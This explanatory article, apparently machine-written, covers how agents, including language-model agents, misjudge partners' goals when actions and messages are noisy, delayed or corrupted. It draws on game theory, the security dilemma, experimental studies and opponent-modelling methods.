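# How AI agents behave when they misjudge each other's goals and cannot rely on their messages

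## What it means for agents to misjudge and mistrust each other

In game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state, a trading program or a robot. Agents that act alongside one another have to guess what the others want from what they do and say, and both can mislead. A harmful act may be a mistake, and a message may get lost, arrive late or garbled, or be a lie. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, and computer scientists now face it when they build programs that work together.

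Two such programs, North and South, might each hold files that the other needs and decide in every round whether to send one. Both follow a rule called tit-for-tat, which is to send in the first round and then do whatever the other appeared to do in the previous round. In round ten, a fault stops North's transfer. South receives nothing, so it withholds its own file in round eleven. North still sends in round eleven but receives nothing, so in round twelve it withholds, while South, having received North's file, sends again. They continue to alternate, with one sending and the other withholding in each round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes the same alternation between two tit-for-tat players after a single mistake.

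Neither program set out to exploit the other. What turns an accident like this into lasting mistrust, and what lets a pair recover from it? An agent can also be too forgiving. If it overlooks every missing file, a partner that intends to take without giving can easily exploit it.

### Two games

Researchers usually study this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses the standard payoffs. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 (the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators get 3 each (the reward), and two defectors get 1 each (the punishment). Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

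The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can work together to bring down a stag, which is worth 4 to each. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does.

| Own choice | Other cooperates, or hunts stag | Other defects, or hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: stag | 4 | 0 |
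| Stag hunt: hare | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other player to do, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always best. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 2, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

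The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave several reasons why a hunter might doubt a partner whose own first choice is the stag. The partner might not understand the situation, might lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or might distrust someone else in the party. If a hunter voices the doubt, the others begin to fear that he will desert. That fear makes them more likely to desert, which makes his own desertion more reasonable, even though none of them is greedy.

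An agent's choice also depends on how much it would lose if its partner let it down. Jervis observes that a person who will starve without a meal today may chase the hare even though he trusts his companions. If the lone stag hunter's payoff falls from 0 to −6, hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if *p* is above 0.8.

### Repeated play and partners that learn

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Repeating the game gives it a reason, provided that nobody knows which round is the last. A player that defects once against a tit-for-tat partner and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). If another round follows with probability *w*, the expected loss exceeds the gain when 3*w* is greater than 2. This means *w* must be above two thirds, so the game must last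 more than three rounds on average. Jervis makes the related point that states can break one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees whether the other has kept its part before it risks more.

With the same payoffs, North and South alternate between earning 5 and 0 after their accident, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they earned before.

Tit-for-tat is an example of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. A person wrote that rule, but in reinforcement learning a program finds its own policy by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards and shifting towards whatever earned more. Many of these methods assume that the way the world responds to an action will not change. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn at once, this assumption fails because each learner is part of the world that the others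 are learning about. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change in a teammate's policy is enough to violate the assumption, even if nothing else in the environment changes. An agent's expected return can therefore rise or fall while its own policy stays the same. For example, a program that earned 3 a round by cooperating will earn 0 for the same action once its partner has learned to defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that the usual guarantees that learning will settle down no longer hold.

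Accidents make this worse. Mahadew and Shock describe a loop in which an agent mistakes an error for a deliberate act and changes its behaviour, and its partner then adapts to the change. A misjudgement can become true this way. If North and South were learners, South's mistaken view of North in round eleven could be accurate by round five hundred.

### What an agent can get wrong

Seeing the missing file, South could be wrong about North's goal, meaning which outcomes North prefers. It might think North would rather have 5 than 3, when North, like the stag hunter, likes the joint result best. South could also know the goal but misjudge the policy. Two agents may both want the highest long-run payoff, but only one ever forgives a missed transfer. Or South could be right about both but wrong about North's intention in round ten, meaning the action North chose, which may differ from the action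 that took place.

An agent is honest if its messages report what it believes. Honesty doesn't follow from an agent's goal, since a friendly agent may bluff and a hostile one may tell the truth. Computer scientists call an agent's estimate of another's goals, policy or next action an opponent model, even when the other agent is a partner.

In practice these errors are hard to separate, because one odd move is evidence about all of them. As Au and Nau (2006) explain in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, when a player departs from its usual behaviour, either something went wrong with the move or the player has changed its policy, and an agent that settles on the wrong explanation may destroy a good relationship.

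People seem to lean towards unkind explanations of what others do. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, draw on earlier psychology to argue that people explain others' actions more by character and intention than by circumstances, and that they think harder about bad outcomes than good ones. An accident that hurts the partner should therefore do more damage than one that helps. They cite a case from Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake and the Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. A short, sharp rise in Cold War tension followed.

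### Where the errors come in

Execution noise is the chance that an agent carries out a different action from the one it chose. Mahadew and Shock write this chance as ε, which applies to each player separately and stays below one half. Even when ε is only 5 per cent, both players carry out their chosen actions in just 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of rounds, so at least one action goes wrong in roughly one round in ten.

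With observation noise, a player's action is carried out as chosen, but someone sees a different one. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) models this by giving each player a private signal, good or bad, about the round. Even when both players cooperate, there are four possibilities: the round can look good to both, bad to both, or good to one and bad to the other, in either direction. The players therefore lack a common record of what happened.

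Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration Supports Reciprocity When There Are Frequent Perception Errors*, explain that a player who knows it defected by mistake can accept the retaliation without hitting back, after which cooperation resumes. Players who disagree about what happened cannot end the conflict this way, because each thinks the other started it. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that a contrite version of tit-for-tat copes well with errors of execution when both players use it, but is vulnerable to errors of perception.

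Authors differ in how they distinguish errors in action from errors in perception. In Boyd and Mathew's model, a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects but believes that it cooperated, while its partner sees what really happened, so the model combines both kinds of noise. Van Lange and colleagues deliberately don't separate the two, and define noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner doesn't. Results about "noise" are therefore comparable only if the reader checks which players knew about the error.

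According to Boyd and Mathew, no one has measured how often such perception errors occur. Simulations have assumed rates of 10 per cent and even up to 50 per cent, and laboratory games have used 12.5 to 15 per cent. Boyd and Mathew think the real rate is high, partly because people judge their own conduct generously. They also mention a sample of 92 joint ventures, of which only 32 still functioned after seven years, but this is weak evidence because ventures end for many reasons besides misunderstanding.

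Messages bring troubles of their own. Suppose North tries to tell South, "The transfer failed, I will send it again." If the message gets lost, South has only silence to interpret. Van Lange and colleagues give the everyday version, in which a network failure stops a colleague from answering an e-mail and the sender resolves to make him wait next time. Corruption changes the content on the way. A delayed message arrives intact, but after South has already retaliated. In the case of a lie the channel works perfectly and North never tried to send the file at all. Better equipment can cure loss, corruption and delay, and it does nothing about lying. (A false message need not be a lie, of course; North may be honestly mistaken about why the transfer failed.)

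An explanation like North's is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not affect the sender's payoff and binds nobody. Au and Nau allow that agents able to communicate might agree on a procedure for reporting accidents, but they believe no procedure is guaranteed to identify the accidents if the agents do not fully trust each other. They offer no proof, but an agent that defected on purpose has every reason to report an accident.

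### Suspicion, as a belief and as behaviour

Suspicion can mean an agent's belief that another agent is more likely than it had thought to intend to exploit or obstruct. It can also mean behaviour that reveals this belief and takes effort or gives up possible benefits, such as checking a partner's work or withholding cooperation. Experimenters often infer the belief from the behaviour they see, but they can be wrong.

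The starving hunter needs *p* above 0.8, so he will go after the hare even if he thinks there is a 0.75 chance that his companion will stay at his post. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is fully confident that the other will cooperate may still defect to get the payoff of 5. Jervis notes that this game has offensive reasons to defect as well as defensive ones. North and South have no beliefs about each other, but because their rule copies the last move, a log of their rounds would look just like a feud.

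An experimenter can estimate the agent's belief more closely by varying the payoffs and watching where the agent switches. An agent that refuses the stag when the lone hunter gets 0 seems to put its partner's reliability below one half, and an agent that still hunts stag at −6 seems to put it above 0.8. This works only if the agent weighs payoffs by their probabilities and has no extra dislike of risk. The experimenter can also ask the agent for a forecast, but then has to decide whether to believe the answer.

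Suspicion is mutual when each agent suspects the other and acts on it, so that each one's behaviour seems to confirm the other's belief. If South inspects every file from North and North doesn't mind, only South is suspicious. The suspicion becomes mutual when North takes the inspections as a sign of hostility and starts to hold files back.

### The security dilemma

In the study of international politics, this idea is known as the "security dilemma", a term John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to be safe. Their power makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours prepare for the worst, and a cycle begins. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. A fleet large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any other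 country's coast, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis then explains that a government that knows its own arms are defensive assumes its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as evidence of bad intent. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and he recommended the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth" to any nation that complained. Jervis also shows that governments can overlook a cooperative outcome altogether. In a 1903 memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, the British army considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

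Agents can misjudge and mistrust each other even when they reason well. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's spiral model, in which states with compatible aims still end up in competition and at war. If a defensive fleet looks the same from the shore as an offensive one, it is reasonable to be alarmed by it. The historical episodes show that such spirals can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often, because Jervis picked them to illustrate an argument and historians cannot look up a government's true goal as an experimenter can look up the goal assigned to a program.

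When the other agent's true goal is known, suspicion can be classed as warranted if that agent does mean to exploit or obstruct, and unwarranted if it doesn't. These labels describe whether the suspicion is correct, not whether it is reasonable, because even an agent that reads noisy evidence perfectly will suspect some innocent partners. Misplaced trust and unwarranted suspicion also do different amounts of harm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps trusting a constant defector gets 0 a round instead of 1, while an agent that keeps defecting against a willing tit-for-tat partner gets 1 a round, after the first, instead of 3. Unwarranted suspicion loses more with these conventional payoffs, but outside the game misplaced trust can easily be the worse mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly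 because of their views about how the First World War had started. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, and that it "helped destroy Europe."

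## Separating damaged messages from changed behaviour

South's missing file in round ten has at least three possible causes. North's transfer may have failed, the file may have arrived without South's software detecting it, or North may have withheld it. South sees the same thing in all three cases. Anyone testing how such agents treat each other therefore has to record, for every action, what the agent chose, what it carried out, what each of the others saw, and what everyone earned.

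| Cause (South sent its own file) | North chose | North carried out | South saw | South earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer failed | send | nothing | no file | 0 |
| South's software missed the file | send | send | no file | 3 |
| North kept the file back | withhold | nothing | no file | 0 |

South can tell from its earnings whether the file arrived. Similarly, in the model in *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, execution noise changes the payoffs but observation noise does not. An experimenter who wants to study observation noise alone must therefore delay showing South its earnings, so that South cannot use them to work out that the file came.

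The tester can't tell from earnings whether a transfer failed or North withheld the file. To distinguish the two, the tester needs a record of North's choice, saved before anything could interfere with it. If North is a language model, this means saving the model's output before another program acts on it.

Faults can reduce cooperation mechanically, by stopping agents' choices to cooperate from taking effect, or behaviourally, by leading agents to choose cooperation less often. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran a prisoner's dilemma in which a computer reversed one choice in eight. In one version, two players who always chose to cooperate would each have earned 6 points a round without the errors and an average of 5.25 with them. This loss is purely mechanical because the players' choices are the same in both cases.

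A tester needs three success rates to measure both losses. Let *a* be how often the agents succeed when there are no errors. In the runs with errors, let *b* be how often their choices would have succeeded if carried out faithfully, and *c* how often they actually succeeded. The behavioural loss is *a* − *b* and the mechanical loss is *b* − *c*, which add up to the total loss, *a* − *c*. A tester who has only *a* and *c* could easily mistake the effects of a broken channel for mistrust between the agents.

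### Corrupted reports in a stag hunt

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, measured *b* and *c* in a stag hunt between language-model agents. They used seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups of two, three or five agents played for one, two or four rounds. A hunt succeeded if the number of agents hunting stag reached a threshold, and the payoffs were the same as in the stag hunt described earlier.

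The agents moved one at a time in a fixed order. Each read all the reports so far, including those from earlier rounds, and then gave an action, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. Before each game, a program picked some agents at random to be "corrupted" throughout. Each time a corrupted agent chose an action, the program recorded the choice privately, changed stag to hare or hare to stag in the public report, and had the same model write a new reason to fit. The changed action also counted towards the result and the payoffs.

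The experimenters didn't tell the agents about the corruption, although the prompt asked them to consider whether they trusted the others. Even a corrupted agent had no way of knowing about it, because its only inputs were its instructions and the public transcript. In the second round, it would see a report of hare under its own name that it had never chosen. Van Lange and colleagues, by contrast, studied noise in which the actor knows about the error.

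Liu and colleagues focused on groups of five in which three agents had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. With one corrupted agent, the agents' original choices would have produced a successful hunt in 97.2 per cent of rounds, and the public actions did so equally often. With four corrupted agents, the original choices would still have succeeded in 77.8 per cent of rounds, but the public actions succeeded in only 12.3 per cent.

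Most of that collapse follows from arithmetic. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses two of their choices, three stags are left and the hunt just succeeds. If it reverses three, only two are left and the hunt fails. With *N* agents and a threshold of *M*, a group that unanimously chooses stag fails once the corrupted share is above 1 − *M*/*N*, which is 40 per cent here. Above that share, a hunt can succeed only if some agents originally chose hare, so public success is a misleading measure of cooperation. Every successful hunt at 80 per cent corruption, where four choices are reversed, required at least two of the corrupted agents to have chosen hare.

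At 80 per cent corruption, *b* is 0.778 and *c* is 0.123, so the mechanical loss is 0.655. The value of *b* may differ from *a*, the rate the group would have reached without corruption, because the agents made those choices after reading false reports. To measure *a*, the experimenters would have needed matching games with no corrupted agents, and they ran none with groups of three or five.

Even without that control, the behavioural loss in group success can't be more than 0.222, about a third of the mechanical loss, because *a* can't be more than 1. But group success misses some changes in behaviour. Two agents out of five can switch to hare without changing the result, so individual agents' willingness to cooperate may have fallen more than this figure suggests.

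There are signs that they did lose some. The uncorrupted agents chose stag less often as corruption rose. Their chance of choosing stag was also about 50 percentage points higher when all the public reports they saw were stag than when none were. This is a correlation among agents that shared the same history, so it doesn't establish that the reports caused the choices.

A reasonable hunter would respond to those reports too. With these payoffs, an agent in the group of five does better by choosing stag if it thinks each of the other four will hunt stag with a probability above about 0.39. Liu and colleagues compared the uncorrupted agents' choices with three simple rules that estimate this probability from the public reports and apply the matching cut-off. Across all the games, the rules agreed with 83 to 85 per cent of the choices, but only about 62 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. That model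 may just play the game badly, since it averaged 3.56 in uncorrupted games between pairs, where five of the seven models earned the maximum of 4.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show what false reports do on their own, because their program always changed the report and the executed action together. To test that, they would have to corrupt only the transcript and let the real choices determine the payoffs.

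### Experiments that separate the errors

Experimenters have done something close to this with people. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) told players in some games that they had a 20 per cent chance of seeing any other player's choice reversed. The computer drew these errors separately for each observer, and payoffs always followed the real choices. Players could pay to punish each other, and the experimenters varied how many had to agree before a punishment took effect. Requiring more agreement increased cooperation in games without display errors but reduced it in games with them. The experiment needed both kinds of game to detect this reversal, which must come from changed behaviour because the errors never altered anyone's actual choice.

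Rand and colleagues studied execution noise and varied whether players could see what their partner had meant to do. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing, and players knew the error rate. When cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, players cooperated 49 per cent of the time without errors, 60 per cent with errors and visible intentions, and 32 per cent with errors and hidden intentions. When cooperating gave the partner 8 points instead of 3, the corresponding figures were 78, 75 and 59 per cent.

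Errors did not noticeably reduce cooperation when players could see that they were errors, but cooperation fell when players had to guess. The comparison is imperfect because three of the six groups came from an earlier study that matched partners differently, but the pattern is the same at both payoff levels.

People sometimes punish an outcome even when they know it was an accident. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, one player chose a die, the roll decided how money was split, and a second player then rewarded or punished the first. Of 30 people in the second role, 11 responded only to the outcome, 14 to both outcome and intention, and none to intention alone. Those players had a single encounter, whereas in the repeated game of Rand and colleagues, players followed a partner's intention in 82 per cent of cases where it differed from the partner's action.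 So if an agent retaliates after an accident, a tester can't infer that it mistook the accident for malice.

It also matters whether everyone receives the same false report. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds while seeing each other's estimates. For some groups, the computer altered an estimate once, before storing it for everyone to see. For others, it altered the estimate separately for each reader. The alterations were the same size, but separate errors partly cancel out across readers, so shared errors produce three times as much variance in the average signal of a group of four. Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong answer. In the stag hunt, everyone received the same false reports, so those results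 may not apply to a channel that garbles each copy differently.

### Late updates in a prisoner's dilemma

A delay leaves every message intact, but it can still change how agents behave. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma continuously for 60 seconds. Each agent could switch between cooperating and defecting every second. A switch took effect only when it reached the central server after a fixed delay, which was also when the other agent learned of it. The experimenters tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with delays from 0 to 20 seconds and ran ten trials at each delay. They told the agents about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward.

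Both models cooperated most when there was no delay. Mutual cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed. Instead, one agent more often defected while the other was still cooperating.

A delay rewards defection, because the defector gets 5 points instead of 3 until the partner's retaliation takes effect. If payoffs accrue every second, a 5-second delay gives the defector 10 extra points. Some of the harm to the partner comes directly from the delay, because a partner that has already decided to retaliate keeps earning the sucker's payoff until its switch reaches the server.

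In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent defected and saw no response. It wrote that the lack of retaliation "indicates patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and chose to defect again. The agent knew about the delay but still attributed the lack of retaliation to its partner's character. In the terms of the previous section, it misjudged the partner's policy. Its judgment was too generous, so cooperation suffered even though the agent wasn't suspicious of its partner. One remark from one trial is weak evidence, though, especially since the prompt asked every agent to infer its opponent's personality before choosing.

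Nishimoto and colleagues argue that at delays of 5 or 10 seconds, one defection quickly leads to another, and the agents fall into a chain of mutual exploitation. They think cooperation recovered at 15 or 20 seconds because responses came too slowly for such chains to form often. They tested this with a simple simulated player that follows tit-for-tat with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 and otherwise defects with a probability that grows with the delay. With suitable settings, it produced a similar U-shaped curve. This player doesn't model its partner's goals, so the curve by itself isn't evidence that the language models misread each other.

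The short trials may also explain the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen in the first second takes effect around second 21, and the retaliation around second 41. The trial therefore has time for little more than one exchange, and the published rates cover only the last 20 seconds. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so by the time a retaliation arrived, the start of the defection that provoked it was no longer visible. The recovery might disappear in longer trials.

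Every agent was also assigned the same personality, with agreeableness and neuroticism at their highest settings and conscientiousness at its lowest. Nishimoto and colleagues think the agreeableness explains why agents so often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. Less agreeable agents might have stayed in mutual defection. The study tested one personality and two models, with ten trials per delay. It shows that delays can change how such agents behave, but the shape of the curve could easily be different for other agents.

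### A procedure for testing

1. **Run the test without errors first, using the same equipment.** Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, placed a program between the agents in language-model teams to lose, delay or alter their messages. In the clean runs, messages passed through the same program unchanged, so the program itself couldn't explain any difference.

2. **Vary one error at a time.** The stag hunt would need four conditions: no corruption, false reports with faithful execution, true reports with corrupted execution, and both errors together. Liu and colleagues ran only the last of these with groups of five.

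3. **Check that each error happened, and don't rely on the agents to notice it.** Zhou and colleagues compared each original message with the delivered one, and set aside runs that ended before the planned fault. Among failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message had gone missing. The tracing tool that Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built keeps separate records of sending and receiving for this purpose.

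4. **Repeat each condition many times.** Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The run took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median was under 7 seconds. They think the delay cascaded through later steps. Language-model runs vary anyway, however, and a few very long ones can produce an average like that.

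5. **Say what the agents knew about the error.** An agent that knows one report in five is wrong has a good reason to overlook a single bad report, and an agent that doesn't know may blame the sender. Rand and colleagues and van Miltenburg and colleagues gave players the error rate, and Nishimoto and colleagues told agents about the delay. The agents in the stag hunt had no warning, so their results can't predict how the same models would act if they knew that some reports were false.

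## Inferring another agent's goals from actions that may be mistakes

A tester can look up what North chose in round ten, but South can't. South knows that the file is missing, remembers earlier rounds and can guess how often transfers fail. It has to infer from this alone what kind of partner North is.

### Weighing a list of possible partners

South could start with a short list of the partners it might be facing and give each a probability. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) calls these possible partners types. A type is a program that takes everything that has happened in the game so far and returns a probability for each action the partner could take next. An expert can write the types, or a computer can generate them from records of past play. After each of its partner's actions, South shifts probability towards the types that predicted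 that action best, then plans its own next action in response to the types it considers likely.

Suppose South's list has two types that North could be. One plays tit-for-tat, and the other ignores South's moves and defects at random half the time. South assumes that 5 per cent of actions are mistakes. Both players have cooperated so far, and South gives tit-for-tat a probability of 0.9, but North then defects.

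A tit-for-tat partner would defect here only by accident, which has a probability of 0.05. The random partner would defect with a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's earlier probability by the probability of the new action under that type, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new belief in tit-for-tat is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.47

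One missing file lowers South's confidence in tit-for-tat from 90 per cent to slightly less than 50 per cent. The size of the drop depends heavily on how often South assumes actions go wrong. Its confidence would fall to 2 per cent if it assumed that 0.1 per cent of actions go wrong, but only to 78 per cent if it assumed that 20 per cent do.

South's belief also depends on the other types on its list. If the second type meant to defect every time, South's belief in tit-for-tat would fall to 0.32 with 5 per cent noise, because a determined defector is more likely than a random one to leave the file missing. Under Mahadew and Shock's general rule for this case, a single defection is more likely to be an accident than deliberate only if the agent's earlier confidence in its partner was above 1 − ε. South would therefore need to have been more than 95 per cent sure that North was playing tit-for-tat.

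Now suppose South retaliates and then sees North defect again. If the players take turns, this second defection is North's reply to the retaliation. A tit-for-tat partner would reply that way with a probability of 0.95, so South's belief in tit-for-tat should rise from 0.47 to 0.63. If South forgets that it provoked the defection and treats it as another 5 per cent accident, its belief falls to 0.08. (When players choose at the same time, as North and South do, one more action comes in between, because North cannot answer the retaliation until the round after it. If North cooperates in that round, the two figures become 0.76 and 0.15.)

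An agent that ignores how its own actions affect another agent's behaviour can start a feud by retaliating and then treating the other agent's response as further evidence of malice.

One advantage of a list of types is that each type covers every situation, including ones the players have never reached. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that if an agent's beliefs give some probability to everything that could really happen, its predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as one likes. Albrecht and colleagues extend this theorem to their own setting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns its partner's type, because an agent can predict a partner's actions perfectly without knowing which type it faces. Albrecht and colleagues also found in experiments that the probabilities an agent starts with can affect its long-run payoffs.

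### Three other kinds of model

Inverse planning starts from goals instead of ready-made behaviours. For each goal that North might have, South works out what a competent agent with that goal would do, and then favours the goals whose plans match what North did. Knowing the goal is useful when circumstances change. If North and South moved on to a stag hunt, a belief about which outcomes North prefers would still help South, much more than a belief that North copies the last move in a prisoner's dilemma. However, South has to solve a planning problem for every goal on its list. It also has to assume that North plans well, or at least errs in a known way, since a friendly partner that plans badly can look hostile. Mahadew and Shock note that a well-known version by Baker and colleagues (2009) treats mental states as hidden causes of behaviour but doesn't separate execution noise from intent.

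An agent can use less computation by ignoring its partner's goals and recording only the partner's reactions. A round of a prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, depending on who cooperated, and the agent only has to estimate how often its partner cooperates after each. For a tit-for-tat partner, the rate is 1 after the two outcomes in which the agent cooperated and 0 after the other two. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) introduces an adaptive program that estimates these rates with averages that give slightly more weight to recent rounds. The program starts as if it had already seen a tit-for-tat partner react once to each outcome. It keeps every estimate between the noise rate and 1 minus the noise rate, because noise makes more extreme values impossible.

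An agent with a complete table can calculate its best reply. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) derived a formula for the agent's average payoff and pointed out that always defecting is the best reply to a partner that always cooperates. So an accurate model of its partner doesn't by itself make an agent cooperative. If South's only goal is its own payoff and it learns that North forgives everything, it will exploit North.

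The table works only if the partner responds to the last round alone. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) shows how it fails against tit-for-two-tats, a rule that defects only after two defections in a row. In a short record of play, a partner using this rule cooperates in two of the three rounds that follow a one-sided defection by the observer. The table therefore contains an entry of about 0.66, which implies that the partner acts partly at random, although it follows a fixed rule. No table with these four entries can describe that rule correctly. Hutter adds that an agent may also have seen too few reactions in some situations, or unrepresentative ones because of noise. In either case, switching to the calculated best reply can, without any gain, destroy a cooperative relationship.

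These models don't have to include what North thinks of South. But North may be withholding files because it thinks South is a cheat, and South's best move might then be to reassure it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed interactive POMDPs for such cases. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a decision in which the agent can't see everything that matters and assigns probabilities to the hidden facts. The interactive version treats the other agent's beliefs and goals as some of those facts. Since North's beliefs may include beliefs about South's beliefs, and so on, the designer has to stop at some level. If South considers ten possibilities at each of three levels, it already has a thousand combinations to weigh.

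Mahadew and Shock call planning with interactive POMDPs optimal but intractable, and use a simpler model without the nesting. Their agent treats its partner's latest intention as hidden and the action as a noisy sign of it, and learns a table of how the partner's intentions respond to play. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that recorded only actions, and so could not represent a partner that meant to cooperate and failed. In games of 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better until noise reached 25 per cent, where the two did about equally well. Tit-for-tat is easy to learn about because it never changes, and two agents that both infer intentions can do much worse.

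| Model | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| List of types | The true partner, or one close enough, is on the list | Someone has to supply the types and their starting probabilities |
| Inverse planning | The partner pursues its goal competently, or errs in a known way | A planning problem for every possible goal |
| Table of reactions | The partner responds only to the last round | Enough rounds to see every kind of reaction |
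| Nested models | The partner reasons about the agent to a known depth | Calculation that grows rapidly with each level |

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) covers roughly the same approaches under the headings of type-based reasoning, plan recognition, policy reconstruction and recursive reasoning. Designers can combine these approaches, as Mahadew and Shock did.

### Why one record fits several goals

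Suppose North and South have cooperated in every round. North might be playing tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats, unconditional cooperation, or grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. All four strategies would have produced the same record, so under Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same however many rounds South observes.

*Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2016) describes software that reconstructs a player's strategy from its past choices. Two tit-for-tat players that open with the same action repeat it forever, so the record never shows how either would react to anything else. Mistakes help the analyst because they push the players into situations they would otherwise never reach. Nay and Gilligan explain that Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) added errors to a laboratory game for this reason. A mistake that damages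 the players' relationship can therefore also show them for the first time how the other responds to a defection.

Even a large and varied record may not single out one strategy. Nay and Gilligan applied their software to 135,388 decisions by people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The model it found, a mixture of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, correctly predicted 82 per cent of the choices held out for testing. Tit-for-tat alone predicted 77 per cent and grim trigger 72 per cent. These two rules respond very differently to a partner that defects once and then cooperates again, yet they correctly predict most of the same choices.

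Even if South knew North's exact strategy, it wouldn't know North's goal. North might play tit-for-tat because it is selfish and expects a long game, because it likes the joint result best, or because it has no preference about outcomes and follows the rule its programmer gave it. All three kinds of agent act alike in round ten. If both players learned that the next round was the last, the selfish agent would defect. The other two would still cooperate, provided South had just cooperated and they expected it to do so again. To tell those two apart, South would have to change something else, such as the payoffs.

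An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. South can infer at most a combination of goal and belief from a single choice, as with the stag hunter who goes after a hare, and can explain almost any choice by adjusting one to fit the other.

South could learn more by defecting on purpose. Some programmers have built agents that probe their partners. Au and Nau describe one by Hingston and Kendall (2004) that made 1 per cent of its moves at random for this purpose. Au and Nau decided against probing because they thought that a deliberate defection could damage a relationship with a partner that adapts, and that most games are too short for an agent to learn a complicated strategy. They also thought that if a partner keeps cooperating, it hardly matters how it would behave in other circumstances.

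### When the true partner is not on the list

An agent using Bayes' rule divides all its probability among the types on its list, even if none of them is right. Suppose North starts to defect every time, while South's list still contains only tit-for-tat and the random partner. The players take turns, and noise is 5 per cent. North's first defection lowers South's belief in tit-for-tat from 0.9 to 0.47, and South stops cooperating.

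From then on, North's defections match what a tit-for-tat partner would do in reply to South's. After four more of them, South's belief that North is playing tit-for-tat is 0.92, higher than before the trouble began. If South then cooperates to make peace and North defects again, the belief drops to 0.54, and the cycle can start over. South keeps trying to make peace with an agent that will always defect, and no amount of evidence will correct South's mistake, because "always defects" isn't one of the strategies it considers.

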